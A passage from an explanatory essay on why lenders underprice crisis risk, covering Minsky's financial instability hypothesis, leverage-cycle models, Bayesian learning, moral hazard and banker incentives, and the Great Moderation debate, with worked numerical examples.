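Everything an economy produces is either consumer goods or investment goods, such as machines and buildings, and the money from selling it goes to wages or profits. Suppose that workers spend all their wages on consumer goods and that the owners of firms spend none of their profits on them. Spending on consumer goods then equals wages, so what remains on each side must also be equal:

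profits = investment

When a government spends more than it collects in taxes, the difference also ends up with firms:

profits after tax = investment + government deficit

Suppose firms owe their creditors $22 billion a year, investment is $20 billion and the government deficit is $5 billion. Profits are $25 billion, so firms as a group can pay. If investment falls to $12 billion, profits fall to $17 billion and firms as a group cannot pay, even if each is as well run as before. If the deficit then rose to $13 billion, profits would return to $25 billion. The full version of the equation also includes foreign trade, saving by workers and spending by owners.

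Firms borrow to invest because they and their bankers expect profits later. Those profits depend on continued investment, so firms can repay what they borrowed only if other firms keep investing.

### From safe debt to fragile debt

Minsky drew two conclusions, which he called theorems, although the 1992 paper does not prove them. The first is that an economy can be stable or unstable depending on how its borrowers finance themselves. Hedge finance tends to dampen disturbances, while a large share of speculative and Ponzi finance amplifies them. The second is that an economy moves from stable to unstable financing over a long period of prosperity.

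The process starts in an economy that is doing well after recent hard times. Lenders and borrowers have left wide margins of safety, so firms can pay their debts even in a poor year. As good years continue, firms pay easily and those that borrowed most prosper most, so the margins come to look wasteful. Bankers accept less protection and firms borrow more. The new debt pays for more investment, which raises profits, and the higher profits seem to prove both bankers and firms right.

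A cautious firm may not be able to avoid the build-up of debt. Minsky described takeovers in the 1960s in which the buyer borrowed against the profits of the firm it was buying. A company with little debt was an attractive target because it had unused borrowing power. Banks also kept finding new ways to borrow and lend, many of which made refinancing more important.

Minsky's main example was the United States after 1945. At the end of the war, safe assets, mostly government bonds, equalled 60 percent of banks' liabilities, and households and firms still feared another depression. They increased their debts slowly, until the ratio of debt to income was back at its levels from before the Great Depression. The first serious trouble came in 1966, with a run on banks' large certificates of deposit. A run on commercial paper followed the failure of the Penn Central railroad in 1970, and in 1974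 Franklin National Bank, which had $5 billion of assets, failed after a run on its overseas branch.

This sequence of nearly twenty years of calm, rising debt and then repeated scares fits the theory well. But it is a single case, and inflation and interest rates were also rising by the late 1960s. Minsky thought the rescues had caused much of the inflation, which makes it hard to separate the two explanations.

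In his account, a boom tends to end when interest rates rise. Firms with half-finished projects have to borrow at almost any interest rate, while banks run short of funds or the central bank tries to restrain inflation. Higher rates raise the cost of new buildings and machines and lower the value of existing ones. Investment falls, and profits fall with it. Some hedge borrowers then become speculative and some speculative borrowers become Ponzi. If lenders refuse to refinance these borrowers, they have to sell assets, and if many sell at once, prices can drop below what the assets cost to produce.

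The result need not be a depression. A central bank can lend to firms and banks that have lost access to credit, and a large government's deficit widens automatically in a slump. Janeway (2026), in *Keynes, Minsky, and Me*, summarises the three ways Minsky thought a deficit helps: it adds to demand, gives firms cash to avoid default, and supplies safe bonds to investors who want them. Minsky thought the huge deficit of 1975 helped prevent a collapse. But a soft landing rewards the people who took the risks. The Levy Economics Institute concludes that each rescue sets up the next boom, and that crises become more frequent and more severe.

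### How this differs from forgetting

In Minsky's theory, calm raises the true chance of a shock, whereas in Guttentag and Herring's that chance can stay the same while lenders' estimate of it falls. In the earlier example, a 4 percent chance of losing 25 percent of a loan made the fair premium 1 point a year. Suppose that twenty calm years leave so many borrowers dependent on refinancing that the chance doubles to 8 percent and the likely loss rises to 40 percent. The fair premium is then 3.2 points. A lender who remembers past shocks but still charges 1 point is charging less than a third of what the risk requires, and a lender with disaster myopia who charges nothing is even further off.

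Each loan can look sound when a bank makes it. The borrower has paid on time for years, its profits cover the interest, and the property securing the loan would sell for more than the debt. But the profits depend on other firms' borrowing, and the property's price depends on other banks' lending, so an honest and thorough loan officer could examine one firm's accounts and find no sign of the danger.

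Tymoigne (2006) argues in *The Minskyan System, Part I* that Minsky's theory does not need irrational lenders. Nobody can know the future, so bankers rely on shared conventions about how much debt is acceptable, and a run of good results loosens them. Tymoigne quotes the economist Albert Wojnilower, whose bank clients often asked in the 1960s how far they could safely depart from the old standards. Wojnilower always advised them to stay with the majority.

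Even so, Minsky's theory requires lenders to make a mistake, unless they have some reason to ignore what they know. If they knew that the whole system was becoming fragile, they could charge for it, and the premium would not be too low. Tymoigne accepts that they must fail to understand how the economy as a whole works, which is a different mistake from forgetting the last crisis. Minsky's theory is also closely related to disaster myopia. *The Dynamics of Leverage and the Belief Distribution of Wealth* (Datta and Sethi, 2023) lists Guttentag and Herring's 1984 article among the attempts to model Minsky's ideas.

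### The leverage cycle

Minsky mostly argued in words. Economists have since built mathematical models in which good times produce fragile debt, but the models differ in what drives the process.

In *The Leverage Cycle* (2010), John Geanakoplos relies on disagreement between investors. In his main example, an asset will pay $100 unless bad news arrives two periods in a row, in which case it will pay $20. Investors range from those certain that each piece of news will be good to those certain that it will be bad. They all start with the same amounts of the asset and of cash. Lenders will lend only as much as the asset is sure to be worth next period.

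1. At the start, the asset costs about $95, and would fall to $69 on bad news. A buyer can therefore borrow $69 and needs only $26 of their own. The buyer's leverage is about 3.7, and the most optimistic 13 percent of investors can afford to own everything.
2. Bad news arrives and the price falls to $69. The owners owe exactly that, so they lose all they had.
3. The asset might now be worth only $20 in the next period, so lenders will lend no more than $20. A new buyer needs $49 of their own, and leverage is down to 1.4. With the great optimists ruined and credit scarce, less hopeful investors set the price.

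The price has fallen by 27 percent, but the investor who was undecided about buying at the start would think the asset's expected payment had fallen by only about 9 percent. The rest of the drop comes from the ruin of the optimists and the loss of leverage. Calm raises leverage. When prices hardly move, the worst price lenders can imagine for the next period is close to today's, so they accept small down payments.

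Datta and Sethi follow a similar market through many periods. When borrowers repay, the optimists who lent to them become richer and can lend more. In one example, investors start with total wealth of 100, and the more optimistic of them lend 47.5. After a good period, these lenders get back 68.9 and total wealth rises to about 121, so their share rises from 48 to 57 percent (the paper gives 69 percent, which does not match its other figures). Borrowing then grows and interest rates fall, until a default shifts wealth back to the pessimists.

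In that model, the premium falls because money moves to people who always thought the risk was small, not because any investor changes their mind. This is another reason a falling premium does not prove that lenders have forgotten anything.

### Leverage that rises as measured risk falls

Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin studied a mechanism that needs no disagreement. Many banks measure their "value at risk", the loss that they expect to exceed only rarely, for example 1 percent of the time. If a bank keeps just enough capital to cover that loss, then

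leverage = 1 ÷ value at risk per dollar of assets

A bank that estimates this loss at 5 percent of assets has a leverage of 20. If markets become calmer and the estimate falls to 2.5 percent, its leverage rises to 40. The bank has followed its rule, but it can now survive a loss only half as large.

Even a bank that keeps its leverage constant will buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $5 of capital, a leverage of 20. If its assets gain 1 percent, it has $101 of assets and $6 of capital, and its leverage drops to about 17. To return to 20, it has to borrow $19 to buy more assets. If prices then fall by 1 percent, it loses $1.20 and must sell almost $23 of assets to get back to 20. These trades push prices further in the direction they were already moving.

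Adrian and Shin found in *Liquidity and Leverage* (2010) that financial firms do expand in this way. *Inside Money, Procyclical Leverage, and Banking Catastrophes* (Brummitt, Sethi and Watts, 2014) states that banks' leverage moves with asset prices, whereas the leverage of households and non-financial firms moves against them.

Brummitt and colleagues model what this can do to a whole market. Their model has a large group of banks, which maximize expected profit while keeping their estimated chance of insolvency below a limit, and a group of more cautious investors, who do not borrow. The two groups always agree on what the assets are worth. After good news, the banks buy assets from the investors with newly created deposits. After bad news, both groups want to sell. As prices fall, the banks come closer to insolvency and want to sell even more, until the investors will buy only at a price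 that ruins the banks. Good news followed by equally bad news can therefore cause a collapse, even though opinion has returned to where it began and the bad news alone would not have caused one.

### The volatility paradox

In *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (2014), Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov found that an economy with smaller underlying shocks may not have smaller crises. They called this the volatility paradox.

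Their model has experts, who resemble banks and entrepreneurs, and households, who use machines and buildings less productively. The experts borrow from households to buy most of these assets. After a large enough loss, they have to sell some to households, who will pay less for them. The lower price reduces the experts' wealth further, so they sell more. If the underlying shocks become smaller, the experts feel safe with more debt and a thinner cushion of their own money, so forced sales do more damage.

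A simplified calculation shows how the two effects can compete:

total loss = first loss ÷ (1 − *k*)

Here *k* is the further loss that forced sales cause for each dollar lost. If a typical shock costs $1 and *k* is 0.5, the total loss is $2. If shocks shrink to 50 cents but higher leverage raises *k* to 0.8, the total is $2.50. These numbers are invented, but in Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model the swings that the financial system creates can also persist or even grow as the original shocks become milder.

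That model supports Minsky's claim that a calm economy can be fragile, but because everyone in it understands how the economy works, it does not explain why lenders would charge too little for the risk. Sudipto Bhattacharya, Charles Goodhart, Dimitrios Tsomocos and Alexandros Vardoulakis came closer to explaining this in *A Reconsideration of Minsky's Financial Instability Hypothesis* (2015) by adding learning. Investors in their model do not know how likely good times are, and raise their estimate after each good outcome. Creditors then lend at lower interest rates, and eventually borrowers move from safer to riskier projects.

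Suppose $100 invested in a safer project returns $110 in good times and $90 in bad, while $100 in a riskier one returns $120 or $50. The safer project has the higher expected return as long as the chance of good times is below 80 percent. A small, reasonable rise in investors' estimate of that chance, from 79 to 81 percent, is enough to make them switch to the riskier project, which raises their loss in bad times from $10 to $50.

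These models show that Minsky's idea is coherent, but not which version of it is right. Leverage rises in one model when optimists grow rich, in another when banks' measured risk falls, and in a third when investors learn from success.

### Objections and replies

Some critics have found the theory too vague to be useful. Tymoigne quotes one who called it a set of "empty boxes" in 1967, and also quotes others, including Ben Bernanke in 1983, who thought it depended on irrational behaviour. The models resolve much of the second criticism. The first criticism is stronger, because Minsky's categories are hard to apply to real cases. Whether a firm is a hedge or a speculative borrower depends on the income it expects, which no outsider can observe.

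Some of Minsky's more specific statements have not held up either. Around 1980 he wrote that ordinary consumer and housing debt could deepen a downturn but not start one, since most households repaid their loans steadily out of wages. The crisis of 2007 to 2009 began with losses on US mortgages. A defender can reply that mortgages had changed by then. Many of the riskier loans of the 2000s had low initial rates for two or three years, and the borrowers counted on refinancing before the rate rose, which made them speculative borrowers in Minsky's terms. This explains well what went wrong, but the explanation was offered after the crisis.

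The theory also does not predict when a crisis will come. In an essay first drafted in 1966, Minsky argued that a long expansion reduces the size of the shock that an economy can withstand, until an event of ordinary size can set off a crisis. That event may come soon or after many years. Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist who knew Minsky, objects to the popular phrase "Minsky moment" because Minsky described a process. By 2006, he points out, banks were financing company buyouts with debt that let the borrower pay interest by issuing more debt. Three years' insurance against a fall in US share prices cost only 2 percent a year.

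Janeway thinks there could be no clearer evidence of Ponzi finance. But buyout loans were only one part of the market, and the worst losses came elsewhere. He also accepts that investors can know a bubble will burst without knowing when. A theory that cannot predict when a crisis will happen can still make testable predictions, such as that crises are more common after long periods of low volatility. Economists have looked for that pattern in the historical record.

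The most damaging objection comes from economists who share much of Minsky's outlook. Marc Lavoie, Mario Seccareccia and others accused him of a fallacy of composition, since what is true of one firm need not be true of all. If a single firm borrows to invest, its leverage rises. But if all firms do so, then by Kalecki's equation their profits rise as well. Suppose firms together have $200 billion of assets and $100 billion of debt, so their leverage (assets divided by equity) is 2. They borrow another $10 billion and spend it on new machines. Their profits rise by $10 billion, and if they use this to repay debt, they have $210 billion of assets and still $100 billion of debt, so their leverage falls to 1.9.

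This argument shows that leverage need not rise in every boom, and Adrian and Shin's finding that non-financial firms' leverage falls when asset prices rise supports this. There are two good replies. First, borrowing raises profits in this way only if it pays for new production. Tymoigne stresses that Minsky's theory covers all kinds of borrowing, and a loan to buy an existing company, house or share adds debt without paying for new production. Second, a firm can become more fragile without owing more if it replaces long-term loans with short-term ones that it must keep refinancing. The theory is strongest for banks and for borrowers who buy existing assets, and weakest for the industrial firms whose investment was central to Minsky's own account.

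## The view that lenders were rational or paid to ignore the risk

Lenders can charge too little for the risk of a shock even if they remember the last one and understand how debt builds up. Some study the record carefully and draw the conclusion a good statistician would, but the record covers a short or lucky period. Others know the odds, or could easily find them out, and lend anyway because most of the loss will fall on somebody else. Economists call both kinds of lender rational, but only the first would raise the premium immediately if told the true odds.

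### Learning from quiet years

Bayes's rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. In a simple version, the lender keeps two counts:

estimated chance of a shock in a year = shocks counted ÷ years counted

Suppose a lender's starting belief, or prior, is equivalent to having seen one shock in 25 years, an annual risk of 4 percent. After 25 more years without a shock, the count is one in 50, or 2 percent. (The formula is exact if the lender's uncertainty follows a beta distribution.) The table compares this lender with the forgetful lender from the earlier example, whose estimate halves every eight years and drops to zero once it is below 1 percent. Both face a possible loss of 25 percent.

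| Quiet years | Learner's estimate | Learner's premium (points a year) | Forgetful lender's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.00 | 4.0% |
| 8 | 3.0% | 0.76 | 2.0% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 25 | 2.0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 75 | 1.0% | 0.25 | 0 |

The learner's estimate never reaches zero because the learner keeps counting the one shock. On $100 of loans, the learner collects about $17.60 over 25 quiet years, nearly twice as much as the forgetful lender but well below the fair $25.

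A careful lender can still be badly wrong. If the true annual chance of a crisis stays at 4 percent, there is a 36 percent probability of 25 quiet years in a row, and a lender who began with exactly the right estimate will have halved it by the end of them. Those quiet years are only weak evidence for the lower estimate, because their probability would be about 60 percent if the true chance were 2 percent, which is only 1.7 times as high.

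The answer also depends on how much history the lender counts. Someone who starts with ten shocks in 250 years has the same 4 percent estimate, but 25 quiet years lower it only to 3.6 percent. A lender who thinks the economy keeps changing has reason to give old evidence less weight. If each year counts for 5 percent less than the year after it, an estimate based on one shock in 25 years falls to 1.3 percent after 25 quiet years and to less than 0.4 percent after 50. This looks much like forgetting, although each step in the lender's reasoning can be defended.

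In a footnote, Guttentag and Herring concede that learning can look like disaster myopia. They write that the Bayesian estimate of a disaster's probability "at some point reaches zero", but that would happen only if the lender also rounded small probabilities down. Haldane also concedes that after a long enough calm, disaster myopia looks increasingly like fully rational updating.

### Learning about a new kind of credit

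Learning about a risk is much harder when there is little history to learn from. *Financial Innovation, the Discovery of Risk, and the U.S. Credit Crisis* (Boz and Mendoza, 2010) applies this idea to the American mortgage boom. Between 1996 and 2006, the net debt of US households doubled from 35 to 70 percent of GDP, after hardly changing for two decades. The value of residential land rose from about 45 to nearly 75 percent of GDP. Over the same period, banks began to bundle mortgages into securities on a large scale, and new laws removed barriers between banks and other financial firms. JPMorgan issued the first credit default swap, a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, in 1997. By the end of 2007, the market for these contracts was worth about $45 trillion. Nobody had data on how the new system would perform in a bad year, which is why Boz and Mendoza call the underpricing of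 its risk "natural".

In one model, households can borrow up to a fraction of the value of their land. The fraction is high when credit is easy and low when it is tight. Households know both levels but not how likely credit is to switch between them, so they estimate this from how often it has switched before. Each easy quarter that follows another makes them more confident that easy credit will last. They learn nothing about how long tight credit lasts, because they have not seen any yet.

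Boz and Mendoza give an example in which the true chance of a switch from easy to tight credit is 5 percent a quarter. Under the starting beliefs they assume, 30 quarters of easy credit lower households' perceived chance of a switch to a little over 2 percent. Households are most optimistic just before the first switch, because until then they cannot rule out that easy credit is permanent. After a few quarters of tight credit, they expect it to last longer than it usually does.

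Land prices amplify both mistakes. Households that expect easy credit to continue pay more for land, and higher land prices let them borrow more. After the switch, falling land prices reduce what they can borrow, which pushes prices down further.

Boz and Mendoza set the period of easy credit in their model from early 1997 to early 2007 and choose starting beliefs that match the returns on mortgage securities in early 1997. The model reproduces 69 percent of the rise in household debt and 53 percent of the rise in land prices. Removing either the learning or the price spiral shrinks the effects by almost half.

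Unbiased learning could therefore have produced a boom of roughly the right size. The model doesn't show that it did, because it deliberately leaves out moral hazard and reckless lending and takes the date of the switch as given. The result also depends on households treating the new system as having no relevant history. Boz and Mendoza mention an earlier boom in securities backed by commercial mortgages, in the 1920s, and anyone who counted that case would have started out less optimistic. A lender has to decide which cases are relevant before counting them, and the belief that "this time is different" can influence that decision even if the rest of the calculation is correct.

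Learning about new financial systems also cannot explain most credit booms. Boz and Mendoza cite a count of booms from 1965 to 2006 in which only 33 percent of those in developed economies and 22 percent of those in emerging economies came after large financial reforms.

### Fears left by the Depression

Past experience can also make investors too pessimistic. In *The market price of risk and the equity premium*, Cogley and Sargent (2008) try to explain why American investors demanded such a high price for bearing risk. They adopt Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's suggestion that the Great Depression left people more afraid of instability. The typical consumer in their model starts with pessimistic beliefs about how often good and bad times follow each other, then revises them over time. Because the consumer overestimates risk, even a moderate dislike of it can produce the high price.

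Suppose the Depression left investors judging risk as if they had seen two shocks in 25 years, an annual chance of 8 percent, when the true chance was 4 percent. After another 25 years without a shock, they would count two in 50 years and correctly estimate the chance at 4 percent. Their premium would have halved, as it did for the lender who began at 4 percent, but here the fall would have corrected a mistake. Someone who saw only the falling premium could not tell whether lenders were becoming careless or correcting an excessive fear.

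Other observations could also distinguish a learner from a forgetful lender. If a learner gives old evidence full weight, the estimate falls by less each year, from 4 percent to 3.85 in the first quiet year but only from 2 percent to 1.96 in the twenty-sixth. A learner should also ignore events that carry no information, such as a film about the Depression or the retirement of a colleague who lived through it. Either could affect a lender who relies on how easily examples come to mind. A learner who hears that borrowers' debts have doubled should raise the estimate even if no shock has occurred. Even if learners discount old evidence, it is still useful to compare lenders who lived through the last shock with those who did not, because a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old should apply the same discount.

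Lenders who were trying to estimate their risk would have wanted data, but banks in the 1970s often lent without it. Their indifference is easier to understand if they had little to gain from an accurate estimate.

### When somebody else bears the loss

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Suppose a bank's only assets are $100 of the loans from the earlier examples, which have a 4 percent chance each year of losing a quarter of their value. The bank has $5 of capital and $95 of government-guaranteed deposits. The fair premium for the risk is $1 a year, but borrowers will pay only 50 cents. The bank's managers know all of this.

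The loans are a bad bet overall, because they bring in 50 cents a year and lose an average of $1. But the shareholders can lose only their $5, an average loss of 20 cents a year, so they come out 30 cents ahead. The government bears the other $20 of the loss, an average of 80 cents a year. Without the guarantee, depositors who understood the risk would demand that 80 cents as extra interest, and the loans would no longer be worth making.

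With the guarantee, the bank gains from any premium above 20 cents, and competition between guaranteed banks could push the premium almost that low. An outsider would then see lenders charging about a fifth of the fair price and might blame disaster myopia, even though no lender had misjudged the odds.

A guarantee can influence banks even if no law provides for it. Haldane describes this as a problem of time inconsistency. A government wants banks to believe that it will let them fail, but once a large bank is about to bring others down with it, a rescue looks like the better choice. Banks can foresee this years ahead. The government's threat is least believable for the banks whose failure would do the most damage, so those banks have the weakest reason to study the risks that might make them fail.

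### Pay that rewards hidden risk

Guarantees affect what is good for a bank's owners, but the people who manage the money may have different interests. Rajan (2005) warned about this in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, two years before the crisis, while he was the IMF's director of research.

According to Rajan, bankers in the 1950s and 1960s earned largely fixed salaries and faced little competition. They gained almost nothing if a bold bet succeeded, and risked a run by depositors if it failed. By 2005, savers had moved much of their money to mutual funds, pension funds and other institutions whose managers earned more if they beat their rivals. Their pay also grew with the amount of money they managed. Investors rush into a fund that has done well but are slow to leave one that has done badly, so a good year adds more to a manager's pay than a bad year takes away.

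Managers then have a reason to take risks that investors cannot see, and tail risk is the easiest kind to hide. A manager who sells insurance against defaults collects a steady premium in ordinary years, so the fund appears to earn high returns at little risk, which investors may mistake for skill. If the chance of a payout is 4 percent a year, the manager has an 82 percent chance of going five years without one, which may be as long as the job lasts.

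Rajan had some evidence that this was happening. In 1994, several US money market funds, which investors regarded as practically riskless, came close to losing some of their customers' money after using risky derivatives to raise returns. Hedge funds that bet on small differences between bond prices lost 2.58 percent on average in their worst month from 1990 to 1997, but 6.45 percent in September 1998 and a further 6.09 percent in October. This pattern suggested that the hedge funds had, in effect, been selling disaster insurance.

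Managers also have a reason to herd, or buy what their rivals buy, because clients and employers tend to forgive a loss that everyone else has suffered. A manager who avoids an overpriced market may be right in the end, but will trail the others during the boom and may lose most of the fund's clients before it ends. Herding makes hidden tail risk more dangerous because it drives prices further from what assets are worth, making a sudden collapse more likely. Rajan thought that low interest rates after a period of high ones increased this danger, as institutions that had promised fixed returns sought riskier investments.

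Kohn (2005), a Federal Reserve governor, replied in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* when Rajan presented the argument to central bankers at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Kohn started from the "Greenspan doctrine", which rested on the Federal Reserve chairman's deep belief in private interest and technological change.

Rajan's argument was mostly about the incentives pay creates, and he could not measure how much hidden risk managers had taken. He also maintained that modern finance had, on the whole, made the world much better off. But part of his forecast was specific enough to check. He worried about institutions that sold guarantees against default, and according to Haldane, the insurer AIG had gross losses of more than $60 billion on such contracts by February 2009.

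### The seminar on stress tests

A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's bank regulator, held seminars on stress tests with financial firms. At the first meeting, officials learned that the stresses the firms routinely simulated were very mild. Haldane recalls that the officials considered disaster myopia as a possible reason, along with the difficulty of allowing for links between banks.

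One of the bankers present offered a simpler explanation. No person or team had any incentive to run a severe test and show the result to management, because if a shock that bad arrived, they would very likely lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs. The authorities, the banker said, would have to rescue the bank and others like it anyway. The other bankers stared at their shoes. The officials were aghast because they believed they had made no commitment to a rescue, but by 2009 Haldane thought the banker had been "spot-on".

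This is one official's memory of a remark by one unnamed banker, told after the crisis, when it made a good story. But the banker was speaking to regulators before the crisis and had nothing obvious to gain by being so frank. The remark also fits how some banks responded when the authorities later asked them to run a severe scenario. They said it would take months, because they did such exercises only once a year to satisfy the rules. Haldane concluded that banks had been using stress tests to manage their regulators.

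The banker, however, admitted only that nobody had a reason to find out whether a crisis was likely. A bank managed this way would have no estimate of the danger, accurate or biased. To outsiders it would look like a bank that had forgotten the danger, and Guttentag and Herring would count its ignorance as a symptom of disaster myopia.

### Banks that see the crisis coming

*Foreseen Risks* (Gomes, Grotteria and Wachter, 2019) takes the argument from incentives furthest. In its model, bankers always know the current chance of a crisis, and a rise in that chance leads them to take more risk.

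Their explanation starts with what a bank stands to lose. Guaranteed deposits are cheap, so a bank can profit simply by taking deposits and buying government debt. The bank's franchise value is the value of being able to keep doing this in future years. If the bank's capital falls below zero, regulators close it, and the shareholders lose the franchise as well as the capital. While crises are unlikely, the franchise is valuable and the bank protects it by investing safely. When a crisis becomes more likely, the franchise is worth less because the bank may not survive to earn the future profits.

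An example with invented numbers shows how the choice can reverse. A bank with $5 of capital can make risky loans that pay exactly the fair premium but would lose $25 in a crisis.

| | Crisis chance of 1 percent | Crisis chance of 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Franchise value | $30 | $10 |
| Shareholders' loss if the bank fails | $35 | $15 |
| Their average loss per year | $0.35 | $0.75 |
| Fair premium per year | $0.25 | $1.25 |
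| Best choice for shareholders | Refuse the loans | Make the loans |

In the full model, more leveraged banks start making risky loans at a lower probability of crisis. A bank with low leverage starts when the yearly chance of a crisis reaches about 5 percent, and one with moderate leverage at about 2 percent. The most highly leveraged banks make risky loans at any probability.

In this view, rapid growth in lending tends to come before a crisis without causing it. Gomes and colleagues simulated 1,000 banks over 10,000 years and found that lending predicted crises about as strongly as it does in historical records, even though lending in their model has no effect on the chance of a crisis. Minsky argued the reverse, that the debt itself creates the danger.

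Gomes and colleagues support their model with facts from the years before 2008. A growing share of American households said in a survey that it was a bad time to buy a house, and that share peaked in 2007. Banks' market value was falling relative to their accounting value. Yet banks held fewer safe assets and raised their leverage. All 12 of the large bank holding companies that the researchers examined also bought back their own shares before the crisis, which used up capital. Gomes and colleagues find it hard to believe that banks as a group became more optimistic while conditions were visibly getting worse.

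That is a fair challenge to any theory in which good news makes lenders careless, but the evidence has other possible explanations. The survey asked households, not bankers, and people may have been complaining about high prices instead of predicting a fall. Overconfident managers who thought the market was undervaluing their bank would also have bought back its shares. Bankers' decisions about their own houses and shares are more direct evidence of their beliefs.

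Gomes and colleagues also compared countries with and without deposit insurance. Where it existed, a rise of 1 percentage point in household debt relative to GDP went with a fall of about 0.5 percent in GDP per person after three years, but they found no significant relationship where it did not exist. Their theory predicts this difference, but most countries adopted deposit insurance only in the late 1980s, so the comparison is partly between recent and earlier decades. They consider their mechanism compatible with neglected risk, since gamblers are harder to notice when some of those around them are too optimistic.

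### Different predictions and remedies

| | Honest learning | Guarantees and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Estimates fall gradually in quiet years and don't depend on the lender's age | Estimates are accurate, or nobody makes them |
| Prices | The premium falls slowly, and is least reliable for new kinds of loan | The premium is lowest where others cover the loss, even soon after a shock |
| Remedies | Longer records, and extra capital in case the estimate is wrong | Fair fees for guarantees, and pay that exposes managers to later losses |

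*Foreseen Risks* differs on prices. In its model, the premium on risky loans rises as a crisis approaches because the investors who set prices also see the crisis coming. Unusually low premiums just before crises would be evidence against this model, but not against the simpler explanation that competition among guaranteed banks lowers the premium.

Rajan's preferred remedy was for managers to keep some of their own wealth in the funds they run. This should restrain a manager who knows about a hidden risk, but one who has honestly come to believe the risk is small would invest willingly and lose money along with everyone else.

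The remedies for bad incentives can also conflict. After 2008, governments gave banks cheap funding in the hope that they would lend more, but many banks bought government bonds instead. Gomes and colleagues explain this as the franchise effect in reverse, in which the subsidy gave banks more to lose and so made them more careful. By the same logic, a government that cut the subsidy to reduce moral hazard could push its weakest banks into gambling.

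## The Great Moderation and the belief that the economy had become safer

A low premium is not a mistake if the danger has really shrunk. By the early 2000s many economists thought it had, because output and inflation in rich countries had fluctuated much less since the mid-1980s than in the decades before. Economists call this calm period, which lasted until 2007, the Great Moderation. The optimists had good data and careful arguments, and they were partly right.

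### The fall in volatility

The best-known account of the calm is *The Great Moderation* (Bernanke, 2004), a speech by Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve and later its chairman. He cited estimates by Olivier Blanchard and John Simon that the variability of quarterly output growth, measured by its standard deviation, had fallen by half since the mid-1980s, and that of inflation by about two-thirds. The United States had gone through only two recessions since 1984, both fairly mild, compared with four in the previous fifteen years. Other rich countries had become calmer at about the same time, although Japan had recently been an exception.

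The size of the fall in volatility depends on the measure. Stock and Watson (2003), in *Has the Business Cycle Changed?*, averaged US growth over four quarters and found that its standard deviation was one-third lower in 1984–2002 than in 1960–1983.

Economists proposed three kinds of explanation. The structure of the economy may have changed, as computers helped firms manage their inventories, services grew relative to manufacturing, and deeper financial markets may have made losses easier to absorb. Central banks may have become better at monetary policy. Or the economy may have been lucky, with fewer and smaller disturbances such as jumps in the price of oil.

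Bernanke said that if luck was the main cause of the calm, there would be "no particular reason" to expect it to continue, and volatility might one day return to the levels of the 1970s. The calm was more likely to last if structure or policy was the cause.

### Policy or luck

He gave much of the credit to monetary policy. His argument uses the Taylor curve, named after the economist John Taylor, which shows the best combinations of stable inflation and stable output that a central bank can achieve. When oil suddenly becomes more expensive, for example, prices rise and output falls. The central bank can raise interest rates to restrain prices, which deepens the fall in output, or cut rates to support output, which adds to inflation. So a central bank that is already doing as well as it can will make inflation steadier only by letting output vary more.

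Suppose the best policies can achieve a standard deviation of 2 points for inflation and 1 for output growth, or 1 for inflation and 2 for output growth. A central bank that merely became tougher on inflation would move from the first combination to the second, making output less steady. During the Great Moderation, both became steadier. Either poor policy in the 1970s had kept the economy well above the curve of best achievable combinations, at 3 and 3 for example, or changes in the economy's structure or good luck had moved the curve itself.

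There is a good case that policy had been poor. In the late 1960s and the 1970s, policymakers often thought unemployment of 4 percent or less was easy to sustain, and they blamed inflation on unions, powerful firms and commodity prices. They let inflation build up, tightened sharply, and then loosened again. Several studies found that before 1979 the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by less than 1 point for each extra point of inflation. If it raised the rate by 0.8 points for each point, then when inflation rose from 4 to 6 percent the rate would rise by only 1.6 points, and borrowing would become cheaper after allowing for inflation. The Fed later responded by well over 1 point. A response of 1.5 would raise the rate by 3 points for the same rise in inflation, making borrowing more expensive.

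James Stock and Mark Watson tested this explanation with simulations. In several models of the US economy, they replaced the Federal Reserve's policy after 1984 with its pattern from before 1979. Under the older policy, inflation would clearly have been worse, but the volatility of output would have been little different. A year earlier, in *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?* (2002), they had attributed 20 to 30 percent of the moderation to better policy, another 20 to 30 percent to smaller disturbances to productivity and commodity prices, and the remaining 40 to 60 percent to "unknown forms of good luck".

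That last share measures what their models could not explain. Economists do not observe most disturbances directly. They infer them from movements in output or prices that a model fails to predict, so better policy can look like luck. If people trust the central bank to control inflation, for example, firms pass on less of a rise in oil prices, and economists infer a smaller disturbance. Hakkio, in *The Great Moderation*, an essay for the Federal Reserve's history website, repeats an analogy by the economist Christopher Sims. If a cook puts out a kitchen fire quickly, the room's temperature barely changes, and someone who later saw only the thermometer readings might conclude that the fire had been small.

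The economist Alice Rivlin raised much the same objection when Stock and Watson presented their work in August 2003 at Jackson Hole, the Kansas City Fed's annual conference. The bank's *General Discussion* also records Watson's reply to people who blamed the earlier volatility on the Federal Reserve's habit of stopping and starting the economy. He said US output growth was about 40 percent less volatile after 1984 than before. The fall was still 30 percent when he left out 1979 to 1983, and 20 percent when he also left out the slump of the mid-1970s. About half of the moderation therefore remained without the years in which bad policy could have done the most damage.

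This is good evidence that policy was not the only cause, but it does not identify the others. Bernanke himself called the debate "very much open" and wondered whether policy had changed sharply enough to explain such a sudden drop in volatility.

### Stronger claims

Other economists made stronger claims. In January 2003 Robert Lucas, whom Guttentag and Herring had cited on the limits of rational expectations, gave the presidential address to the American Economic Association. In the address, *Macroeconomic Priorities*, he said that macroeconomics had succeeded in its original purpose and that its "central problem of depression prevention has been solved, for all practical purposes".

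Lucas wanted economists to work on taxes and long-run growth, because he thought they had little left to gain from smoothing out recessions. He calculated what share of consumption a typical person would give up to be rid of all fluctuations:

gain = ½ × aversion to risk × (standard deviation of consumption around its trend)²

From 1947 to 2001, the standard deviation of US consumption per person was 3.2 percent. With a risk aversion of 1, the welfare gain from eliminating this volatility is ½ × 0.032², or about one-twentieth of 1 percent of consumption. With a risk aversion of 4, the top of the usual range, the gain is still only 0.2 percent.

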